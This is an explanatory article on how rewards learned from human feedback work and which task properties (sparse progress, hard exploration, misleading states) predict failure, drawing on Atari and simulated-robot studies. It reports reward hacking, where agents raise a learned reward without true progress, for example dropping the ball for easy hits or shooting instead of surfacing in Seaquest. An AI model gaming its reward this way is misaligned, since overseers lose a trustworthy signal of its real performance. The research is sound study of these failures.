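# Which task properties predict failure when rewards are learned from human feedback

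## How is a reward learned from human feedback, and what counts as failure?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems towards goals that are hard to write as a formula. People compare examples of a system's behaviour, a neural network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the system then trains to earn high scores from that network. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to two independent papers from 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled it up to Atari games and simulated robots, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

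Learning rewards from human feedback has had uneven results from the start. An agent trained this way learns Pong from very few comparisons but makes no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with long stretches between rewards. Identifying which task properties separate the two cases requires some knowledge of how the training works.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state (the current situation) at each step and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the sum of the rewards over an attempt is the return, often with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The state is the room temperature, the actions are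 heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat switches at random at first and learns to heat the room when it is cold. Someone has to write the reward rule, which is easy for a thermostat, but it is much less clear what to write for a robot that should scramble an egg.

### The training loop

RLHF replaces the written rule with a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to score behaviour. The model's scores are the agent's reward. Christiano and colleagues built a version that runs in the following loop.

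1. The policy acts in the environment, at first more or less randomly, and the program records what happens.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips from the recordings, each one to two seconds long.
3. A person watches both clips and marks one as better, calls them equally good (a tie), or declares them impossible to compare, in which case the program discards the pair. This takes three to five seconds.
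4. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.
5. The policy trains on the reward model's scores, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
6. The program draws new clips from the changed behaviour, and people compare those.

People see very little of what the agent does. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used at most 6,800 comparisons, including 500 made before the main training began, for 50 million steps of play. The compared clips cover less than 1% of the agent's experience, and for the rest the agent depends on the reward model's predictions.

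The last step of the loop matters because a policy in training keeps reaching situations that no earlier clip contained. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but never to score any, and played endless identical rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips. Coverage is how much of the behaviour that matters appears in the data shown to labellers.

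### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison is not a number, so the method needs a bridge from one to the other. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise contests. Write $R(A)$ for the sum of the learned rewards over clip A. The model assumes that a labeller prefers A to B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

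Suppose the rewards in clip A sum to 3 and those in clip B sum to 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Training then makes the predictions match the labels by minimising the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

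where the sum runs over all the labelled pairs. The pair $(\mu_A, \mu_B)$ is (1, 0) if the person chose A, (0, 1) if the person chose B, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. In the example, a vote for A costs the model 0.13 and a vote for B costs it 2.13, so a surprising label pushes the network much harder than an expected one. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it compactly: fitting a reward model is logistic regression on reward differences.

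Labellers also make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. One wrong click on an obvious pair then adds at most about 3 to the model's cross-entropy loss.

The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' sums. Clips that sum to 103 and 101 give the same 0.88 as clips that sum to 3 and 1, so the offset of the learned reward is arbitrary. Its scale is arbitrary in a weaker sense. Doubling the sums to 6 and 2 changes the prediction to 0.98, but the scale reflects how consistently the labeller chooses, not how many game points a clip is worth. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that a labeller who errs exactly as the formula assumes reveals how far apart the clips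 are, whereas one who never errs reveals only their order. In practice, researchers rescale the learned reward to a convenient size; Ibarz and colleagues did so every 100,000 steps. They also point out that comparing clips worth 10 and 11 points produces the same label as comparing clips worth 10 and 100, so the label doesn't record the size of the difference.

The missing offset can change which policy is best when attempts vary in length. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a maze in which the reward is −1 for every step until the agent reaches the exit. Adding 2 to every reward changes no comparison between equally long clips, but the reward for each step becomes +1, so the best policy is never to leave. Both Atari studies avoided this problem by hiding the ends of episodes from the agent, so play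 became one continuous run.

Knox and colleagues also doubt the formula's assumption that people judge a clip only by the rewards inside it. If one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another shows a car scraping the wall while escaping a crash, most people would prefer the second, even though the first contains no penalty so far. In a grid-world experiment, a model based on how far each clip departs from the best possible play predicted people's choices better than one based on summed reward. The standard formula often produces good policies anyway. A later paper from this line of work, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), suggests this may be because the formula, when fitted to judgements based on such departures, recovers a measure of how good each action is, which an agent can learn from.

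### The version for language models

RLHF for language models uses the same formula and loss on a simpler problem. The state is a prompt, the action is a whole reply, and people compare two replies to the same prompt. Lambert lists the main differences from the classic set-up. The reward model usually gives one score for the entire reply instead of one per step, and the reply does not determine which prompt comes next. The policy also starts as a pretrained model that writes fluent text, whereas a game agent starts from nothing. Developers want to preserve that starting point, so they subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from it. RLHF is now one stage in a longer training sequence that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

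### What counts as failure

Failure here means low true reward after training. The true reward is the measure researchers use to check the result, such as the game score or a success test, and an agent learning from human feedback never receives it. The most informative baseline for judging what counts as low is usually an agent trained directly on the true reward. If that agent also fails, the human feedback is not the cause.

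Reward hacking is one kind of failure, in which the policy raises the learned reward through behaviour that does not raise the true reward. Published definitions differ in strictness. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes an agent that does well by the proxy and badly by the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which reward hacking occurs when the best policy under the proxy does worse than some reference policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the most useful warning sign during a training run, which is that the proxy score rises while independently measured performance falls. That paper adds that an exploit can also leave performance flat, so the definition used here does not require a fall.

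In many failures, the learned reward never rises much and neither does the true reward, so the agent isn't hacking. Ibarz and colleagues listed four possible causes of a bad result. The reward model may not fit the labels, or the agent may be unable to maximise the learned reward, even if that reward is sound. Labellers may also make mistakes, or they may want something other than the true reward. For example, people judging Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, which made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball occasionally and get an easy hit on the restart.

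Synthetic labels help to separate these causes. A program answers each query by adding up the true reward in each clip and choosing the clip with the larger sum, which removes both human causes, mistakes and differing goals. If an agent still fails, the problem is in fitting or optimisation. The labels are the problem if it fails only with human ones. To separate mistakes from differing goals, Ibarz and colleagues corrupted synthetic labels at controlled rates. Their human labellers erred 5% to 10% of the time, and synthetic errors at that rate did little harm in most games but badly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

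Synthetic labels require a task with a known true reward, which is the kind of task that can do without human feedback. Using them also removes the help that people give. On one simulated walking robot, human labels worked better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour an upright posture.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows mathematically that a bad output can disrupt optimisation even without a top score. If the reward model rates the output somewhat above the policy's current average, the policy can stall near it long before finding anything better.

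The four causes also leave out failures of coverage, in which the true reward is low because no labelled clip resembled what the agent ended up doing. This can happen even when the reward model fits every label it has and the agent successfully maximises the learned reward, so neither "poor fit" nor "poor optimisation" describes it well. Several of the task properties below lead to this kind of failure.

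### Five properties of tasks

Each of these properties disrupts the loop at a particular stage.

| Property | Meaning | Where it disrupts the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse progress | Most behaviour shows no measurable advance towards the goal. | Comparison: most pairs look equally good, so the labels carry little information. |
| Hard exploration | Untrained behaviour almost never reaches the states that matter. | Acting: the recordings contain no clip of those states for anyone to prefer. |
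| Misleading intermediate states | Some states look like progress but draw the agent away from the goal. | Comparison, then policy training: people favour such a state and the agent settles there. |
| Success that is hard to see | A clip does not show whether the agent did what it should. | Comparison: people guess, or judge by appearances. |
| Irrelevant features that correlate with success | Something of no value in itself tends to appear when the agent does well. | Fitting: the reward model gives the credit to the wrong thing. |

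Sparse progress and hard exploration often occur together, but they are different problems. A random player may find a rare reward fairly often over millions of steps, so the goal is reachable even though the labels are sparse. In another game, points may come steadily at first while the player never reaches the states that matter later.

Misleading states matter most when labellers engage in shaping, which means rewarding steps they think lead to the goal as well as the goal itself. Skalse and colleagues restate a known result that one form of shaping is safe. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ never changes which policies are best. Here $\Phi$ is any rating of how promising a state is (zero where the task ends), and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. With no discount, the agent gets a bonus on entering a promising state and loses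 it on leaving, so going round in circles gains nothing. People comparing clips don't subtract the bonus when the agent leaves, so if they like the look of a state, the agent may collect the reward for it again and again.

The early robot experiments partly avoided the problem of success that is hard to see. The standard versions of those tasks penalise large joint torques, which a viewer cannot see in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. This was reasonable, but it means their results come from tasks already edited to suit human judges.

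Some failures that seem to come from the task are caused by the algorithm. Enduro is a driving game where the player must overtake other cars. In a comparison that Ibarz and colleagues published of agents trained on learned rewards, the agent using A3C, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, scored 0, while the agent using DQN, which estimates the value of each action, scored 1,600. Christiano and colleagues attributed A3C's difficulty to random exploration, which seldom gets the car past another one. Human labellers overcame this by rewarding any progress towards overtaking. Enduro is therefore hard to explore for one algorithm under one kind of label, and calling it a hard-exploration task without that qualification would be misleading.

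Clip length is also a choice, and a longer clip may contain a difference that a shorter one misses. A property belongs to the task to the extent that the problem it causes persists when such choices change. Of the five properties, hard exploration is the least determined by the task alone, because it depends on what the policy can do before training, and a pretrained language model can already do a great deal.

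## Which games and simulated robot tasks has it solved, and which not?

The early evidence comes from two studies that together covered eight simulated robots and ten Atari games. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score to hide the true reward from the Atari agents.

### Simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues began with eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In five of them, a body such as a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant" has to move. The other three are balancing a pendulum, balancing a double pendulum, and keeping the tip of a robot arm on a target. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they slightly outperformed it. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model also rewards behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so the agent gets a useful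 signal earlier.

Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient, except on the ant task, where they were better. But each human result comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the tasks.

The simulated robot tasks suit short clips well. Labellers watching the hopper had to prefer the robot whose centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by height. A clip of a second and a half nearly always shows both. Clips of the single pendulum were harder to compare, because in many pairs both pendulums had fallen over or one was off the screen. The true rewards are also simple formulas in the robot's positions and velocities, and Christiano and colleagues noted that a simpler method would have been enough for these tasks alone.

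The agents also learned some behaviours for which nobody had written a reward. The hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. The researchers gave this feedback themselves. With no true reward to check against, the evidence is a video.

### Seven Atari games

The Atari results were more mixed. The table compares A3C agents trained on synthetic labels with A3C agents trained on the true reward.

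| Game | What the player does | Result with synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Shoots enemy ships and avoids their fire | Matched or came close to the true reward with 3,300 labels |
| Pong | Knocks a ball past an opponent's paddle | Matched or came close with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest | Steers a submarine, shoots fish, collects divers, surfaces for air | Came near in the end, but learned more slowly |
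| Q*bert | Jumps between blocks to change their colour | Came near in the end, but learned more slowly |
| Space Invaders | Shoots descending ships | Never matched, but often passed the first level |
| Breakout | Breaks a wall of blocks with a ball | Never matched; scored 20, or 50 with enough labels |
| Enduro | Overtakes other cars | Failed, and A3C also struggled with the true reward |

Christiano and colleagues also trained one agent per game on 5,500 human comparisons, which took about five hours of work. On most games, these agents did as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. The researchers suspected that the shortfall came from labelling mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the game.

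Enduro and Q*bert were exceptions to the pattern. In Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did much better than the one trained on synthetic labels and beat A3C on the true reward, thanks to the labellers' reward shaping. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues thought the short clips might be too confusing to judge. Since each game had only one run, the failure could also have been bad luck.

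### Nine Atari games, with and without demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues kept six of these games and dropped Space Invaders, for which they had no demonstrations. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because these games are hard to explore. Most of their runs used synthetic labels, in one of four amounts ranging from about 1,100 to 6,800. Some agents started from scratch, while others first imitated an expert game tester, who had recorded three to nine episodes of each game.

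Without demonstrations, the agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Hero, extra labels did not help. Q*bert agents with demonstrations and 1,100 labels beat agents with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. In most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference, and in Enduro they hurt performance because the tester who gave them played worse than the agents. A later section on exploration discusses why demonstrations help in some games and not others.

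The next table shows the scores with demonstrations, 6,800 synthetic labels, and extra automatic comparisons that always ranked the tester's clip above the agent's. The "true reward" column gives the score of the same algorithm, DQfD (a version of DQN that starts from demonstrations), when it trains on the game score.

| Game | Learned reward | True reward | Learned as % of true | Tester's average |
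|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19 | 11 | – | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 122 | 72,415 |
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 79 | 16,204 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 65 | 33,220 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 64 | 89,210 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 62 | 641 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 33 | 71,023 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 27 | 38 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 4 | 74,374 |

(Pong scores can be negative, so a percentage would mean little.)

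Ibarz and colleagues point out that the learned reward is at a disadvantage here. The agent in the "true reward" column receives the score at every step, whereas the other agent has only a few thousand comparisons. Reaching 60% to 80% of the true-reward score is therefore a fairly good result.

The Private Eye score of 52,000 overstates the method's success, because much of it probably comes from the demonstrations. Simple imitation is hard to beat in that game even with the true reward. Adding ordinary comparisons to the demonstrations made the agent much worse, and it recovered only when automatic comparisons favouring the tester were also added.

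Seaquest is the clearest failure. The agents never learned to surface, partly because of how the researchers set up the experiment. They hid the ends of games from the agent and replaced them with a small penalty. A submarine that never surfaces runs out of air, but the agent gains more from the extra time spent shooting than it loses to the penalty. Another reason is that the comparisons didn't show how much more a player earns by bringing up a full load of divers than by shooting fish.

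Seaquest looks like a modest success in the 2017 results because the agent was compared with a weaker baseline. The 2017 agent scored 1,200, and the 2018 agent without demonstrations scored 1,000. On the true reward, A3C scored close to 1,200, while DQfD scored 12,400. Whether reward learning "matches" ordinary reinforcement learning on a game therefore depends heavily on how good the ordinary agent is.

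In Breakout, scores vary a lot between runs because high scores come from tunnelling, and only some runs discover it. Tunnelling means knocking a hole in the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The tester never did this in the demonstrations.

### The same games with a different learner

The two studies also used different learning algorithms, but all of these agents used synthetic labels and no demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues published the scores side by side.

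| Game | A3C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

Only Pong and Seaquest have about the same results in the A3C and DQN columns. Judging by the A3C column alone, Enduro looks impossible and BeamRider easy, but the DQN column suggests nearly the opposite.

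Some of these differences are noise. DQN scored higher on Q*bert (7,800) and BeamRider (4,000) with about half the labels than with all of them. Its Q*bert score with half the labels also beat A3C's, which was 5,000 with 3,300 labels. The set-ups also differed. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks and asked about clips on which the networks disagreed, while Ibarz and colleagues trained one and picked clips at random.

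The Enduro gap is real, however, and appears even without a learned reward. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports scores for several algorithms trained on the true reward for 2.5 million steps. On Enduro, PPO, an algorithm of the same kind as A3C, scored 13, while DQN scored 589 and Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, scored 1,601. The BeamRider gap does not appear in these results, where PPO scored 479 and Rainbow 5,982. These runs were only a twentieth as long as the ones in the table, so they aren't conclusive, but they don't support the idea that A3C's kind of algorithm is better suited to BeamRider.

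### Do synthetic labels predict what human labels will do?

Most research in this area uses synthetic labels because they are free. If human labels worked much worse on some tasks, results based on synthetic labels would be misleading.

Ibarz and colleagues found that human labels worked better than synthetic ones only in BeamRider. In most of the games they tested, the two did about equally well, but human labels were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, partly because people tried to encourage behaviour that the game score does not reward. In the earlier results, human labels did better than synthetic ones in Enduro and on the simulated ant task.

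In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) looked at how the difference changes during training. They used three tasks from DeepMind Control, a set of simulated bodies, where a two-legged walker has to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority vote became the label. Labelling stopped after 190,000 of the 500,000 training steps.

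Up to that point the two kinds of label gave nearly equal results. Afterwards they separated. As a fraction of what an agent earned when it trained on the true reward, the averages for the rest of training were:

| Task | Human labels | Synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Standing is the easiest of the three tasks to learn from the true reward, and it has the largest gap. After one round of labels on nearly random movement, the order was reversed, and agents with human labels did better on all three tasks, for example 0.87 against 0.69 on walking.

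Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people give good guidance while an agent's behaviour is poor but struggle to steer it once it is close to the goal. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit well with their finding that labellers agreed with one another much more in the last round than in the first. The labellers were therefore not just guessing by then. Training only on the pairs with the most agreement did not help.

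Larger comparisons mostly come from offline training, in which the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and doesn't act until the final test. For *Uni-RLHF* (2024), about 100 paid workers with no background in reinforcement learning labelled 2,000 pairs of clips for each of five Atari games.

| Game | True reward | Synthetic labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
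| Breakout | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Enduro | 196.9 | 189.5 | 191.5 |
| Pong | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Q*bert | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |

The crowd labels do better in all five games, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the lead is smaller than the spread between runs. The Breakout result differs from the 2018 experiments, where human labels were clearly worse. One possible reason is that offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded play, so an agent has less room to exploit a labeller's preference for seeing the ball hit.

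On simulated robots, the gap between synthetic and human labels is usually small. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score across seven sets of recordings of 78.6 with synthetic labels and 75.5 with human ones (higher is better). Nearly all of the difference comes from two sets of recordings of a walking robot. In one of them, the score fell from 108.1 with synthetic labels to 90.8 with human ones. Results with synthetic labels therefore seem to be a fair guide to which robot tasks are feasible, but a poorer guide to how good the finished behaviour will be.

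### What newer methods have changed

The most recent Atari results with human labels come from *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), another offline method. OPRIDE selects the pairs of clips that should be most informative about which policy is best, instead of trying to make the reward model accurate everywhere. For each game, fifteen people with gaming experience made 50 comparisons each, or 750 in all. The table gives OPRIDE's scores and those of the best of four other offline methods.

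| Game | OPRIDE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| Breakout | 256.7 | 153.7 |
| Q*bert | 13,535 | 8,294 |
| Seaquest | 3,478 | 2,941 |
| Asterix | 427 | 357 |

These are good scores for so few labels. The Breakout score is three times what Ibarz and colleagues reached with 6,800 labels, and the Seaquest score is seven times theirs, although still far below the 12,400 that DQfD scored using the true reward. The comparison with earlier work isn't fair, though, because an offline agent starts with recordings of the game and doesn't have to discover anything by itself. The results show that the choice of questions matters a great deal, but none of the five games is among the three hard-exploration games, so they show no progress on Montezuma's Revenge.

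Yang and colleagues also tested OPRIDE and four other methods on 24 tasks from Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm handles objects. With ten synthetic comparisons per task, OPRIDE scored above 85 on four tasks, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. None of the five methods reached 30 on assembly, box-close, push-back, disassemble or handle-press.

More labels raise some low scores much more than others. Going from 10 to 100 comparisons raised the score from 51 to 84 for pushing an object and from 50 to 80 for hammering, but only from 27 to 38 for disassembly. On handle-press, all five methods scored between 27.9 and 28.7, which suggests that the recordings or the offline learner limited the scores and that the labels hardly mattered.

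A high offline score is evidence for reward learning only when a meaningless reward does much worse. Yang and colleagues trained the same learner with a reward of zero everywhere, which carries no information about the goal. On the push task it scored 57.5, against 59.1 with the learned reward. In soccer, an agent trained on the true reward with its sign reversed scored 44.0, against 45.4. On the sweep task, however, the learned reward raised the score from 29.0 to 78.5.

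The recordings a learner trains on can matter more than the task. In *Uni-RLHF*, one offline learner controlling a robot hand that opens a door scored 107 with the true reward and 106 with crowd labels when it trained on recordings of an expert policy, but only 3 and 5 when it trained on recordings of human demonstrations. Something similar happens in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot navigates a maze. OPRIDE scored 87.5 in the smallest maze and between 21 and 28 in the two large ones, but in *Uni-RLHF* even the true reward produced scores of only 42 and 30 in the large mazes.

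There is less recent evidence from people labelling an agent as it learns. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers made 400 comparisons while a Meta-World arm learned to open a window. PEBBLE, a widely used method from 2021, performed poorly with so few labels. An agent that started with a rough hand-written reward and learned a correction to it did better. The volunteers could see each clip's total reward on screen, which is more help than most labellers would have.

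Results from such methods vary widely between runs. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports PEBBLE's results on one Meta-World task, sweeping an object into a hole, with a tenth of the labels wrong at random. The final return had a mean of 850 and a standard deviation of 934. The early studies based their conclusions about human labels on one run per task.

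### The tasks and their properties

The next table shows four of the five properties for each early task. A dash means that neither early study reported the property for that task.

| Task | Result | Sparse progress | Hard exploration | Misleading states | Success hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving robots | Nearly matches true reward | – | – | – | – |
| Pong | Matches true reward | – | – | With human labels | – |
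| BeamRider | Matches with A3C, 79% with DQfD | – | – | – | – |
| Space Invaders | Improves, never matches | – | – | – | – |
| Enduro | Depends on the learner | – | For A3C | – | – |
| Q*bert | 64% with demonstrations | – | Partly | – | Possibly |
| Breakout | 27% with demonstrations | – | Partly (tunnelling) | With human labels | – |
| Seaquest | 4% with demonstrations | – | – | Yes (shooting instead of surfacing) | – |
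| Hero | 33% with demonstrations | – | Yes | – | – |
| Montezuma's Revenge | No progress without demonstrations, 65% with them | Yes | Yes | With human labels | – |
| Private Eye | No progress without demonstrations, above true reward with them | Yes | Yes | – | – |

The table has no column for irrelevant features because neither study tested for them. The closest evidence comes from Christiano and colleagues, who trained an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars and found that it had trouble when the background changed.

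This table is too small to show which properties cause failure. Both games with sparse progress are also hard to explore, so their failure doesn't show which property was responsible. Hero is hard to explore, though its progress is less sparse. Isolating the effect of sparse progress would require a game that has it but is easy to explore, and the table includes none. Space Invaders fell short despite having none of the listed properties.

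Several entries are also explanations that researchers came up with after seeing a bad score. Q*bert, for example, was described as "possibly" hard to see after the 2017 agent failed with human labels. A year later, an agent trained on human labels of Q*bert clips of the same length did about as well as one trained on synthetic labels, although, unlike the 2017 agent, it had demonstrations to start from. Testing whether the clips were the problem would require varying their length while keeping the learner, the demonstrations and the number of labels the same.

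## Why does sparse progress leave the reward model little to learn from?

We can't use the Atari scores to separate the effect of sparse progress from that of hard exploration. Simple arithmetic about comparisons gives a better idea of the effect of sparseness, because the arithmetic holds however the agent explores.

### Most comparisons end in a tie

Call anything that earns true reward, such as picking up a key, a reward event, and let $q$ be the share of clips that contain one. Suppose that all events are worth the same and that no clip contains more than one. A labeller who judges by the true reward then has a preference only when exactly one of the two clips contains an event. For a pair drawn at random, the probability of this is

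$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

In the simple case, at most half of the pairs have a winner, which happens when half of all clips contain an event. If only 1% of clips contain one ($q = 0.01$), about 2% of pairs have a winner. With 6,800 labels, the most that Ibarz and colleagues used, the reward model would then get about 135 preferences and 6,665 ties.

A tie between two clips without an event is still useful evidence that the differences between them, such as where the player is standing, don't matter. Christiano and colleagues note that ties provide significant information as long as they are not too common. They also report that ties never made up a large majority of their labels, because they compared clips instead of single states. In the simple case above, an event must occur in at least 21% of clips to keep ties to two-thirds of the labels. But ties alone can't identify the goal,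 since a reward model that gives zero to everything fits all of them perfectly.

The agent's experience may contain many events even when the labellers see few. Fifty million steps make two million 25-step clips, so at $q = 0.01$ about 20,000 of them contain an event. The labellers see 13,600 clips, and about 136 of those contain one. Choosing clips better could therefore help a lot when progress is sparse, but it can't help an agent that never reaches a rewarding state.

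### The floor on the loss

The best prediction for a tie is 0.5, which still gives a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. A confident, correct prediction of a preference gives a loss near zero. The average loss therefore cannot fall below the share of ties times $\ln 2$, which in the example is $0.98 \times 0.693$, or about 0.68.

A model that has learned nothing and predicts 0.5 for every pair has a loss of 0.693, and a perfect model's loss is about 0.014 lower. If half of the clips contained an event, the difference would be 0.347, which is 25 times larger. On a sparse task, finding the event therefore lowers the average loss only slightly, and a loss close to the minimum is weak evidence that the model has found it.

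Ibarz and colleagues saw this floor in their experiments. The share of ties varied a lot between games, and the high share in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye raised the floor. The reward model's loss came fairly close to the floor in those two games, as it did in BeamRider and Breakout, but it was 50% to 100% above the floor in Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest.

The reward model's loss looked worst on Enduro, at more than four times its floor, yet the agent learned to play the game well. Enduro awards points continuously according to the car's speed, so a synthetic labeller marks one clip as better even when the two are nearly identical. The reward model failed to predict many of these close comparisons but learned the important events, such as crashes. The loss is therefore a poor guide to which games the agent will learn to play well, unless you also know what the labels contain.

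### Mistakes on tied pairs

The numbers above may explain why labelling errors at the human rate of 5% to 10% hurt performance on Montezuma's Revenge so much more than on most games. This explanation assumes that a labeller who makes a mistake on a tied pair picks a winner at random.

| Error rate | Correct preferences | False preferences on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 135 | 0 |
| 5% | 128 | 333 |
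| 10% | 121 | 667 |

At either error rate, most of the preferences in the data are false. This result assumes that labellers sometimes mistake ties for preferences. If they recognised every tie and only confused winners with losers, a 10% error rate would produce just 13 wrong labels.

False preferences on ties also point in random directions, so with enough labels they would cancel out. With only a few hundred labels, they cancel only partly. A rare sight that appears in one clip in each of three such pairs has a one in eight chance of being in the preferred clip every time. Because a game contains many rare sights, the reward model may learn to value some of them, and the agent will then seek them out.

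This can't be the full explanation, because Private Eye also has many ties and Ibarz and colleagues name only Montezuma's Revenge as sensitive to errors. But their noise experiment left out the automatic comparisons that favoured the tester's clips. Without these, the Private Eye agents did badly even when there were no errors, so errors could reduce their performance less.

Much higher error rates are tolerable when labels are plentiful. In an experiment described in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, yet the trend predicted by the paper's theory still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. The theory also implies that noisy labels need more comparisons before the trend emerges. In a sparse task, by contrast, only a hundred or so of the thousands of labels could counteract the noise.

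### Why comparisons convey size poorly

Even a correct preference doesn't record how much better the winning clip is. Ibarz and colleagues point out that when a clip beats one worth 10 points, the reward model can learn whether the winner is worth 11 points or 100 only if it happens to get comparisons that connect the two clips through others with intermediate rewards.

Seaquest shows why such links may not exist. Suppose the submarine can shoot at most three fish in the length of a clip. Labelers prefer a clip in which it surfaces with a full load of divers to any clip of shooting, so the labels imply that the delivery is worth more than three fish. The labels would be the same whether it was worth four fish or four hundred. But collecting the divers takes much longer than one clip, so the agent has to weigh the delivery against all the fish it could shoot in that time. If the reward model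 values the delivery at four fish, the agent will keep shooting.

A labeller who sometimes errs can reveal more about the size of the difference in reward between two clips than one who never errs, provided the errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Under that formula, the labeller picks the worse clip less often as the difference grows.

| Gap in reward | How often the worse clip wins | How much an error in the estimated probability grows when converted to reward |
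|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 5 times |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 10 times |
| 5 | 1 in 150 | 150 times |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 22,000 times |

Telling a reward gap of 5 from a gap of 10 takes hundreds of comparisons just to see a few in which the lower-reward option is preferred. The slope of the Bradley-Terry curve is roughly $e^{-\Delta}$ for a large gap $\Delta$, and the last column gives the reciprocal of that slope.

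*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces a known theoretical problem to this slope. For all earlier algorithms that collect labels during training, the number of labels guaranteed to be enough grows exponentially with $R_{max}$, the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. The paper proves that an algorithm called SE-POPO avoids this exponential growth, which earlier researchers had conjectured might be unavoidable.

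SE-POPO trains a language model in rounds. Each round compares replies from the policy in training with replies from a fixed opponent, and the improved policy becomes the next round's opponent. Many earlier methods kept the starting model as the opponent. The policy soon beats that model almost every time, so the labels stop showing how to improve further. With an opponent of similar strength, the result stays uncertain and each label remains informative.

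The number of labels SE-POPO needs grows with the seventh power of $R_{max}$. This is a theoretical improvement over exponential growth, but if everything else were equal, it would reduce the number of labels only once $R_{max}$ passed about 21. The practical gains were modest. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat replies, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with SE-POPO scored 40.1, compared with 38.2 for XPO, the best earlier method that explores deliberately, and 36.1 for iterative DPO, a standard method. The training labels came from another model, not from people.

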